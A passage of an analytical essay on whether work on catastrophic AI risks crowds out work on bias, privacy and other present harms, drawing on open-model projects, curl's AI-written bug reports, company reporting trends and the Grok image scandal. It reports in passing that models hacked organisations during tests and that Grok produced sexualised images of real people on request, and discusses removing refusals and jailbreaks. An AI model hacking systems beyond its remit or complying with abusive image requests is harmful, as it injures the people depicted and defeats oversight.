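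Their second result is more relevant to crowding out. Of the 7,092 models, 789 had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models from May 2023 to June 2024 by their average score on six tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A model that scored one standard deviation higher had 53 percent lower odds of coming with a description of risks. The odds were also lower for models from companies and higher for models from larger teams.

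This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which people neglect work that earns no reward. The leaderboard rewarded accuracy but not honest reporting of bias. Competing for a higher rank may therefore be a volunteer project's equivalent of product development, and it may displace safety work more often than tests for weapons risks do.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Only about 69 of the 789 models described any risks, and the researchers compared models at a single point in time instead of following developers. Developers who care about rank may never have intended to write about risks. And because model cards put bias, risks and limitations under one heading, the study can't show whether a paragraph about weapons replaced one about discrimination.

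The researchers also did not judge whether the descriptions were any good. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 model cards, found that developers often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely went into depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had cards, but only 21.2 percent of the 500 had a policy on acceptable use.

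Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which respondents called the risk section the longest and hardest part of a model card. They also note that official guidance divides the work among developers, experts on social effects and managers, so a lone developer has to fill all three roles. Many developers leave the job to whoever uses the model next. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) counted 108 cases of advice to downstream developers, most commonly to carry out their own risk assessment, compared with 48 cases of measures taken during development and 13 of measures taken afterwards. Much of the advice was too general to act on. Leaving the assessment to others saves the model's developer time, but every company that builds on the model has to start it from scratch.

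### Apertus, OLMo and Deep Ignorance

Projects with paid researchers do much more safety work. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the work behind the Swiss model in detail, and most of it concerns documented harms or the rights of people whose text the team used. The team removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to text collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the multilingual data. The team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It also trained classifiers to recognize toxic text in nine languages and dropped the worst-scoring 5 percent of documents in each. Finally, it changed the training method so that the model would rarely recite passages word for word.

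The work on weapons was simpler. Team members first disabled the model's refusals, since users could do the same after release, and then questioned it by hand about improvised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some answers looked alarming, but none was more useful than sources people can already find quickly. This is the marginal risk test that CDT Europe asked for, and a small team can run it in this form. A few manual checks were adequate for a model well behind the frontier, but a much stronger model would need more.

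The same round of checks covered medical misinformation, claims about private individuals, military uses and propaganda in languages with few speakers. The model was worse at resisting false medical claims in less common languages. The team left that problem for later work and found nothing serious enough to delay the release.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is publicly funded, granted the computing time. The main training run used about 6 million chip-hours, worth about $12 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The team wrote that it chose its filters partly to comply with the AI Act's provisions on data. This supports the earlier finding that the rules for ordinary general-purpose models lead small developers to focus on copyright and training data.

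The Allen Institute for AI develops the OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) argued that openness would speed up research on harms, and that a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk because comparable models were already available under permissive ones. The licensing argument is about marginal risk, and it weakens as a model approaches the frontier. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's researchers tracked safety during training with tests from two earlier projects, then added four more because other developers commonly used them. What a project measures can therefore depend heavily on which tests already exist. The institute is a non-profit but far richer than a volunteer group. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models.

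EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as an online group of volunteers, worked on one of the disputed risks by leading *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering. Three of the ten authors were from EleutherAI and seven from the UK AI Security Institute. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, donated the chips for developing the filters, and the researchers used a British public computing cluster to test attacks on the models. A fellowship programme partly supported the lead author.

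These contributors probably would not have worked on bias otherwise. Staff at a government institute for AI security, for example, were unlikely to spend the time auditing recruitment software. The donated chips are a less clear case, since EleutherAI might have found another use for them. O'Brien and colleagues do report giving up some capability for the safety research. They stopped training their models once the models could answer half the questions on a biology test, and used the rest of their computing power for more filtering experiments, which left the models weaker than others of their size.

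The Apertus report also allows a rough check for crowding out across projects. It gives scores for 20 open models on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The correlation between the scores is only about 0.04. If developers had improved refusals by neglecting work on bias, models that did well on one test would tend to do badly on the other. If the two kinds of work overlapped a lot, models would tend to do well or badly on both. Google's Gemma 3 27B did well on bias and badly on harmful requests, ALLaM 7B did the reverse, and Marin 8B did fairly well on both. The scores give no sign of a strong trade-off, but this is weak evidence because they also depend on a model's size and general ability, and HarmBench covers harassment and copyright as well as weapons.

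### What a removable safeguard is worth

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so money spent on those safeguards protects mainly against harm from people who leave them in place.

Nearly all users of an open model may leave a safeguard in place if it prevents accidental harm. A clinic that downloads a model doesn't want it to repeat personal data from its training text, so the clinic has no reason to remove the protection, although further training could weaken it by accident. People who want a weapon, or a sexual image of a classmate, have a strong motive to remove the safeguards that stop them. Suppose refusal training costs $100,000. If nine-tenths of the harm it would prevent in a closed model comes from people who would remove the training from an open one, the same $100,000 prevents only a tenth as much harm in the open model.

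Open projects therefore have a good reason to spend less on some safeguards than a closed company would, even if they think the risk is just as serious. A safeguard is less valuable when the user wants the harm, because that user can remove it. This applies to documented harms as well as speculative ones. Abusive images are a documented harm, and refusals to produce them are as easy to remove as refusals about weapons.

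The Apertus team reasoned similarly. It did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a safeguard) and left that to companies that run the model for others. It put more effort into filtering the training data, which users can't undo as easily.

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user the same day. An open project can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain in circulation. Testing is therefore more useful before an open release than after it, but volunteers tend to find faults by using the finished model.

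### Tools that projects share

Shared tools save a project most of the fixed cost of testing. The Apertus team ran five public safety tests that other researchers had written. One of them, HarmBench, has questions on biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright. One run therefore gives some information about both speculative risks and documented harms.

Projects can also share classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of hazards. The Apertus team used it to score a test of toxic language so that they could run the whole test on their own machines. They also cut the test to a tenth of its original size and released the shorter version for others to use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the user writes, so projects can use it for any harm they can describe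 clearly.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27 million from philanthropies and technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It offers free software for finding and reviewing abusive material, with child safety as its first priority. These tools are more useful to people who run an online service than to people who only publish a model.

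| Tool | Who maintains it | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, for running tests | UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the chosen tests cover |
| HarmBench, a set of test requests | Academic researchers and the Center for AI Safety | Weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, copyright |
| BBQ, a set of test questions | Academic researchers | Social bias |
| Llama Guard, a classifier | Meta | Crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, privacy, weapons |
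| gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier | OpenAI | Whatever the user's policy describes |
| ROOST's moderation software | ROOST | Child abuse and other abuse on online platforms |

Most of the tools that cover weapons also cover harms that the critics consider neglected. A small project that adopts them gets some coverage of both for little more than the cost of running them. That coverage is less thorough than a specialist's assessment, which a few dozen questions about biological weapons can't replace.

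Shared tools also have faults that a small team may not notice. Most work best in English. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked their model to translate a rough but joking exchange from Portuguese, OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese original but gave the English translation a high score for violence. A project without Portuguese speakers might have recorded the high score as a fault in its model. Small projects also depend on the maintainers, several of them large AI companies, to update the tools and decide which risks they cover.

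### Machine-written reports and the people who read them

AI work done outside a project can also take up its maintainers' time. The curl project, whose data-transfer program has billions of installations, is an unusually well-documented case because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it regularly. Curl trains no AI models, but people now use AI to search its code for security flaws, and someone at the project has to read the reports they send.

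Curl had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since April 2019. By January 2026 the reviewers were getting so many worthless AI-written reports that Stenberg decided to end the payments. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of that year, none of which identified a vulnerability. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he wrote of the "serious mental toll" of disproving invented flaws. LWN also reported from a talk that he had already tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He had banned people too, but they could open new accounts.

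The reports then became much better, which increased the work. By April 2026 curl was getting about one a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Reviewers confirmed 15 to 16 percent as vulnerabilities, and another 30 percent described less serious bugs. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Projects also receive duplicate reports, because several people often run the same tools. The maintainer of HAProxy, a program for distributing network traffic, said in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that keeping such flaws secret until a fix was ready had become pointless, since someone else could publish them the next day.

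A false vulnerability report can be quick to dismiss, but a plausible one takes longer. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work and notes that reports rarely include a fix. In October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for several days. At an assumed four hours each, handling them would take 40 hours a day, which would require five full-time reviewers. Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything written by AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the flaws were real and that ignoring them would leave users exposed. He also sells support for curl and has promised his customers secure releases.

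Instead, the project changed its rules so that, from 26 October, it would handle reports of low and medium severity in public, where more people could help, and keep only the most serious ones private. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes because, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Daniel's week*, many people were submitting AI-written changes that they did not seem to understand.

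Curl's experience shows that safety work can crowd out other things in a volunteer project, even though nobody can order volunteers to do it. The extra hours came partly from weekends, and Stenberg said that he and several teammates gave up free time. The increase came from cheap tools for finding flaws, not from a rule about speculative risks, and much of the resulting work made curl safer.

AI companies have started to offer help, mostly through access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The donations can pay people to assess and fix the flaws that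 projects find using the credits.

Curl joined another Anthropic service, OSS Scanner, at the end of October. On 5 November, Anthropic emailed the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. It rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low, and it often suggested a fix, which other reporters rarely do. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) points out that the project had asked for the scan and that others would probably have found the same flaws. But at four hours each, the 45 claimed vulnerabilities would take one person more than a month to assess.

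Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen in April that curl mainly needed paying customers, so that it could pay people, including himself, to spend more time on it. More money would not have let the security team grow quickly, because the work requires rare skills and much of it was private at the time.

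## Where safety money, staff and research have gone

Large AI companies report less about bias than they did a few years ago, which fits the critics' account. Showing that work on speculative risks caused the decline is much harder, because companies don't normally publish how many hours or dollars they spend on each kind of safety work. Researchers have instead counted papers and scored the documents that come with new models. Those records and announcements of staff moves point more often to commercial competition and politics than to weapons testing, but they are too limited to rule out that work on speculative risks displaced work on bias.

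### What would show crowding out

To show that an increase in one kind of safety work caused a decrease in another, a researcher would need figures for both at the same company over several years. Even if bias work fell in the year that testing for weapons risks rose, a new chief executive or a change of government might have caused both changes. The researcher would also need an event that increased only the work on severe risks, such as a legal duty that applied to one company but not to a similar one.

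Suppose company A trains a model just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and company B stays just below it, so only A takes on a new duty. At first, each spends 20 staff-months a year on documented harms and 10 on speculative risks. A year after the duty begins, A spends 14 on documented harms and 20 on speculative risks, while B spends 18 and 10. Work on documented harms has fallen by six months at A but also by two at B, so the duty probably caused about four of the six. A has added ten months of work on speculative risks, so each added month has displaced about 0.4 months of work on documented harms. A larger safety budget or overlap between the tasks accounts for the other 0.6.

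The two most relevant studies fall well short of this design. Both measure what companies publish, but a company can publish less while continuing the work. Neither study examines an event that affected only one kind of work.

### What company researchers write about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and a language model check to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A language model then sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

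Company research had concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Attention to bias had declined, and most of the influential work on it came from universities. A separate keyword search found mentions of high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. After dividing the credit for jointly written papers, the researchers counted about five company papers that mentioned advertising, marketing, hiring or recruitment, compared with 16 from universities. For medicine, the figures were nine and 53.

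The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Safety and reliability of all kinds made up about 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers. The universities had no products to launch and no duty to test for weapons risks, yet their share of papers on high-risk uses was only two percentage points higher. Pressures that only companies face therefore can't fully explain why companies neglect these subjects.

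Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, by which they mean a focus on unlikely but potentially catastrophic futures. They think this focus spread from companies to universities. The ideological explanation is close to the critics' claim, but the study's categories can't test it. The alignment category includes research on deception and power-seeking, but also anything that makes a model functional, helpful and harmless. A paper on teaching a chatbot to follow instructions goes in the same category as one on loss of control, although better instruction-following mainly makes a better product. Because each paper gets only one category, a study that trains a model to give fewer prejudiced answers may count as alignment work rather than bias work.

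A fall in papers may also reflect secrecy. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. A company that stops publishing its studies of bias may still be doing them, but outsiders can no longer check or reuse the results.

### What developers report at release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined the reports that developers issued with 186 models, along with 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A report got 0 for no mention of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, one of the critics.

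The table gives yearly averages for four subjects, calculated from the study's quarterly figures and weighted by the number of models. "Sensitive content" covers hate speech, violence and culturally offensive material.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
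| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The score for bias fell by a third between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed level. Privacy reporting was poor from the start and did not get clearly worse. Results for these documented harms therefore did not follow the same trend, as they might have if weapons testing had simply taken time away from work on both.

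The largest fall was in environmental reporting, which is also the fall that crowding out explains least well. A developer that has just trained a model knows how many chips it used and for how long, so it can make a rough energy estimate in a few hours without a safety specialist. One of the ten developers that Reuel and colleagues interviewed in September 2025 said companies stay silent because the environment has become "a touchy subject". Another said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A third said companies concentrate on toxic output because it can embarrass them, while bias is less closely tied to reputation.

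The lower bias score for 2024 comes entirely from the second half of that year. The score dropped from 0.87 in the second quarter to 0.23 in the third. The first draft of the EU's Code and Donald Trump's win in the US presidential election both came that November, so neither can have caused the drop. The timing fits somewhat better with a promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish plans for managing severe risks. This supports the critics only weakly, because the sample had just 15 models in one quarter and 22 in the next, and it includes many developers that never made the promise. In the third quarter of 2025, just as the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the score rose to 1.09, again based on very few models.

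Following a single company over time avoids some of this noise. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Google's and Anthropic's reports also became less detailed. This is the best evidence that reporting on bias declined at large developers, and that the averages don't just reflect the addition of many minor models.

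But the study doesn't show whether Meta's or Google's work on weapons rose as their reporting on bias fell. It left out reports written with outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because these deal with subjects such as biosecurity.

Companies may also have left work on bias to others. Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. Part of that gap comes from the method, since outside studies were found by searching for these subjects, while a developer's report could omit them and score zero. Still, some division of labour would make sense, because a university can test a released model for bias, while a weapons test may require dangerous knowledge and access before release. If companies did leave bias to others, their own work on it fell without an equal fall in bias testing overall. The same arrangement would work poorly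 for privacy, however, because outsiders often can't see the training data.

The study also provides a little evidence about small developers. Non-profits and companies both averaged 0.56 across all seven subjects. One interviewee from a non-profit blamed a lack of research staff for the shortage of social impact evaluations. CDT Europe makes the same point about limited capacity, but here the lack of staff held back work on documented harms even though there was no new duty to test for weapons.

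### Grades for nine companies

If crowding out were severe, companies that do well on catastrophic risk would tend to do badly on present harms. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works mainly on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
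|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with higher grades for current harms also tend to have higher grades for existential safety. The correlation is about 0.75, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. No company has a higher grade for existential safety than for current harms, although the panel may grade existential safety more strictly.

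This correlation proves little. Six of the nine companies have an F for existential safety, so it comes entirely from the gap between them and the three leaders. For a sample of nine, the usual formula gives a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 0.95, which understates the uncertainty because six of the values are identical. The leaders are also richer than most of the others and publish more, which would raise both grades. The same experts gave both grades, so a good opinion of a company in one area may have influenced its grade in the other.

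More importantly, the grades measure a company's work at one point in time, so they can't show whether work on one kind of risk has crowded out work on another. If Anthropic had halved its work on bias to pay for tests of weapons risks, it might still have the best grade in both categories. The category of current harms is also broad enough that panel members used it to raise companies' growing military work, which has nothing to do with hiring tools.

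The more informative exceptions are Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese companies with a C- for current harms and an F in the other two columns. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership. If that is right, regulation can steer effort towards some harms and leave others almost unaddressed, as critics say of the EU's Code. But the pattern is the opposite of the one those critics fear, because the companies' higher grade is for current harms. The ratings also don't show that attention to one set of harms reduced attention to the other.

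### Six percent of research computing

Anthropic has disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report for Reuters that the company's draft stock-market prospectus gave no spending figure for safety research. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, costly staff and safety.

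The 6 percent share doesn't separate bias from biosecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million. This is a rough figure, because the share comes from one week and may use a narrower definition of research. Even if it is ten times too high, a company of this size could afford the computing for a bias test costing $10,926, the top price for HELM.

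Cash is not obviously short either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the public prospectus of October, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Computing power and experienced people are scarcer than cash. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, and that it treats its chips as a single pool for all kinds of work. Tom's Hardware noted that the company did not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers.

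The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus described safety research as competing with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. That supports the critics' opponents, who argue that safety work competes with product development rather than with other safety work. However, a prospectus covers what could hurt investors' returns, so it would have little reason to mention two safety teams competing for the same engineer.

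Anthropic's legal form gives its managers some freedom to favour safety. According to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against responsible AI development. This duty covers a rejected job applicant as much as the victim of a pandemic, and the company decides how to choose between them.

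### Where Anthropic found its extra safety staff

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from product work to security, reliability and privacy. The move added staff to work on at least one documented harm, privacy breaches.

In November Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The earlier group came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards) and inference (running the finished models). The resources for safety work therefore came from both capability research and serving customers, as in Gan's model, but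 here they included staff as well as chip time.

These moves are the clearest evidence that a leading developer can expand safety work without taking resources from other safety work. They are weaker evidence about work on documented harms, because Anthropic did not list discrimination among the destinations it announced in November, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of the people who moved specialized in bias. Some of the new work also protects the business, such as the restricted computing clusters Anthropic built to make its models and research secrets harder to steal. It would have had commercial reasons to build them anyway.

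It is also unclear what prompted the change. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a security incident and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* sets the decision beside a series of incidents from that year, including Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Loss of control was by then a practical problem for the company as well as a predicted one. The October prospectus had already revealed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

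Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too, and that it was understating to investors how much it would give up for safety. The November delay is evidence against the first conclusion and for the second. Six weeks matters in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a company with less money or a smaller lead might refuse to accept such a delay.

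### Why companies cut their ethics teams

Critics of the focus on catastrophe can point to cuts to teams that worked on bias and other social harms. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, when Elon Musk cut about half the company's staff after buying it, citing heavy losses. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation in autumn 2022, when an executive told the team that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. It laid off the rest of the team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, but kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products, saying it wanted them closer to product development.

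None of these companies said it needed the money or the people for work on catastrophic risks. Companies choose the reasons they give in public, but these explanations fit what the companies did next, which was to cut costs or speed up their products.

Teams working on speculative risks suffered in much the same way. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had led it with OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

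Product development seems to have taken resources from both OpenAI's team on speculative risks and the ethics teams at other companies. If companies had been shifting resources from documented harms to speculative risks, OpenAI's team should have grown as the ethics teams shrank. However, the cases are few, and they drew attention because people complained to journalists, so they would not include a company that quietly moved one fairness researcher to biosecurity.

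### The UK institute drops bias

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's earlier work had included tests for biased output.

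This is the most explicit case of a public body giving up work on a documented harm while putting severe risks first. It could especially affect small developers. A five-person company can still run a bias test with the institute's free software, but someone other than the institute has to write the test.

The government did not say that the institute lacked the staff to do both. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. If that is true, the announcement displaced little. The motive was more likely political than a lack of staff. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, and Britain was trying to build good relations with a new American administration that was hostile to work on bias.

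The new remit also doesn't separate speculative harms from documented ones, as the critics do. The government dropped the harm that had become politically contentious but kept those that almost everyone opposes, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are both documented. The institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI. Only months before, CDT Europe had asked for child abuse material to be added to the EU's list.

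A similar change in the United States strengthens the political explanation. WIRED reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had removed references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test for cyber and biological risks, so here too the government kept working on severe risks after dropping fairness. A researcher who saw only that one series held up while the other fell might conclude that safety work had crowded out fairness work, when an election had changed what the government wanted.

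### xAI and the Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks at first like the critics' perfect example. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign only the safety chapter of the EU's Code. It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Around the end of the year, users of its chatbot Grok began asking it to undress people in photographs posted on the social network X, and it complied on a huge scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

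xAI accepted duties on the risks that critics call speculative, then caused one of the largest documented harms from any AI product. But the chapters it rejected cover documentation and copyright, and signing them would not have obliged it to block such images. The safety chapter came closer to requiring this, because it obliges signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four fixed ones.

There is also little sign that xAI spent heavily on severe risks, so that spending probably didn't crowd out much other work. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company and described large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI's F for current harms in the institute's index may partly reflect the scandal, which came before the index's cut-off, but the company also got a D- for risk assessment and an F for existential safety.

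The images came from a product decision. xAI had marketed a "spicy" setting for sexual content since August 2025, when competitors generally blocked such requests. In January 2026, as regulators in several countries investigated or threatened to investigate, X limited image generation to paying users. Within days it announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Since the company could add restrictions that quickly, it had probably held off because it had no reason to act before regulators put pressure on it, not because it was short of engineers.

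The episode does support a narrower complaint about the Code, that a company could gain credit in Brussels for signing the safety chapter while giving almost no attention to a serious present harm. The multitask model predicts this when outsiders reward a signature and can't yet see the work behind it, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Naming intimate images in the Code, as CDT Europe requested, would have made the neglect easier to spot.

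### Politics and competition as rival explanations

Politics explains why some documented harms lost attention while others did not. Bias and energy use became politically contentious, and developers told Reuel and colleagues that they avoided both subjects. Sexual images made without consent did not become contentious. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. A shortage of safety staff would not explain why bias in particular lost attention. But politics explains the earlier cuts less well, because Microsoft and Meta broke up their teams in 2023 and the bias score in release reports fell before the 2024 election.

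Competition fits those years better than crowding out does. It also explains why companies have retreated on catastrophic risks as well, which crowding out does not. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Speculative risks are very unlikely to have taken over the safety budget at companies that are also loosening their commitments on those risks.

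But competition alone doesn't explain why the remaining effort took the form it did. As deadlines in American and European law approached, the same companies published longer safety frameworks for severe risks, while their reporting on bias became vaguer. This fits the critics' second premise, that rules and norms steer effort towards speculative risks. It doesn't establish their third, that work on documented harms falls as a result, because a company under political pressure to say less about bias would have done so even if it had no weapons tests to run.

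If weapons testing displaced bias audits, removing the duty to test would free staff to do the audits. But if developers stopped reporting on bias because it brought them trouble and no customers, those staff would more likely work on the next product. A regulator that wanted the audits would then have to require them directly, and the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems would help job applicants more than shortening the list of catastrophic risks would.

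## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Many critics go beyond developers' budgets and say that talk of AI destroying humanity draws the attention of the public and politicians away from harms that people already suffer. This claim needs different evidence, because attention doesn't divide the way staff time does. An engineer who spends a month on weapons tests can't spend that month on a bias audit, but someone who reads about extinction can still be angry about a biased hiring tool.

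### Worry and attention

Psychologists have long asked whether people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry. Survey evidence that people still worry about biased AI therefore doesn't show that newspapers still cover it or that legislators still hold hearings on it.

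Extinction and bias, however, are both concerns about AI, whereas the virus and the climate are separate subjects. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways attention to one could affect the other. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories a month about the dangers of AI, two on extinction and eight on other harms. If the extinction stories increase to six and the total stays at ten, the other harms lose half their coverage. But if alarm about extinction makes the editors more interested in AI generally, and the total grows to fifteen, the other harms get nine stories, one more than before. Häggström, a mathematician who says he mostly sympathizes with the people working on extinction risk, thinks which of these happens is an empirical question.

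### The argument, premise by premise

The complaint became common in mid-2023, after prominent researchers and company heads signed a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from that June, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race each other, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that the debate lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert.

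Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this complaint into a formal argument so that they could test it. Existential risk, in their usage, mainly means the risk of human extinction. Their first premise is that talk of this risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
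3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders direct legislation at AI systems that may exist later.

The second premise is that if talk of catastrophe has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The institute has an interest in the argument failing, so the evidence deserves a close look.

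Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success would have both attracted investors and frightened people. They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics and civil society groups signed the extinction statement too. They add that tobacco and energy executives became powerful in their own policy debates while playing down risks.

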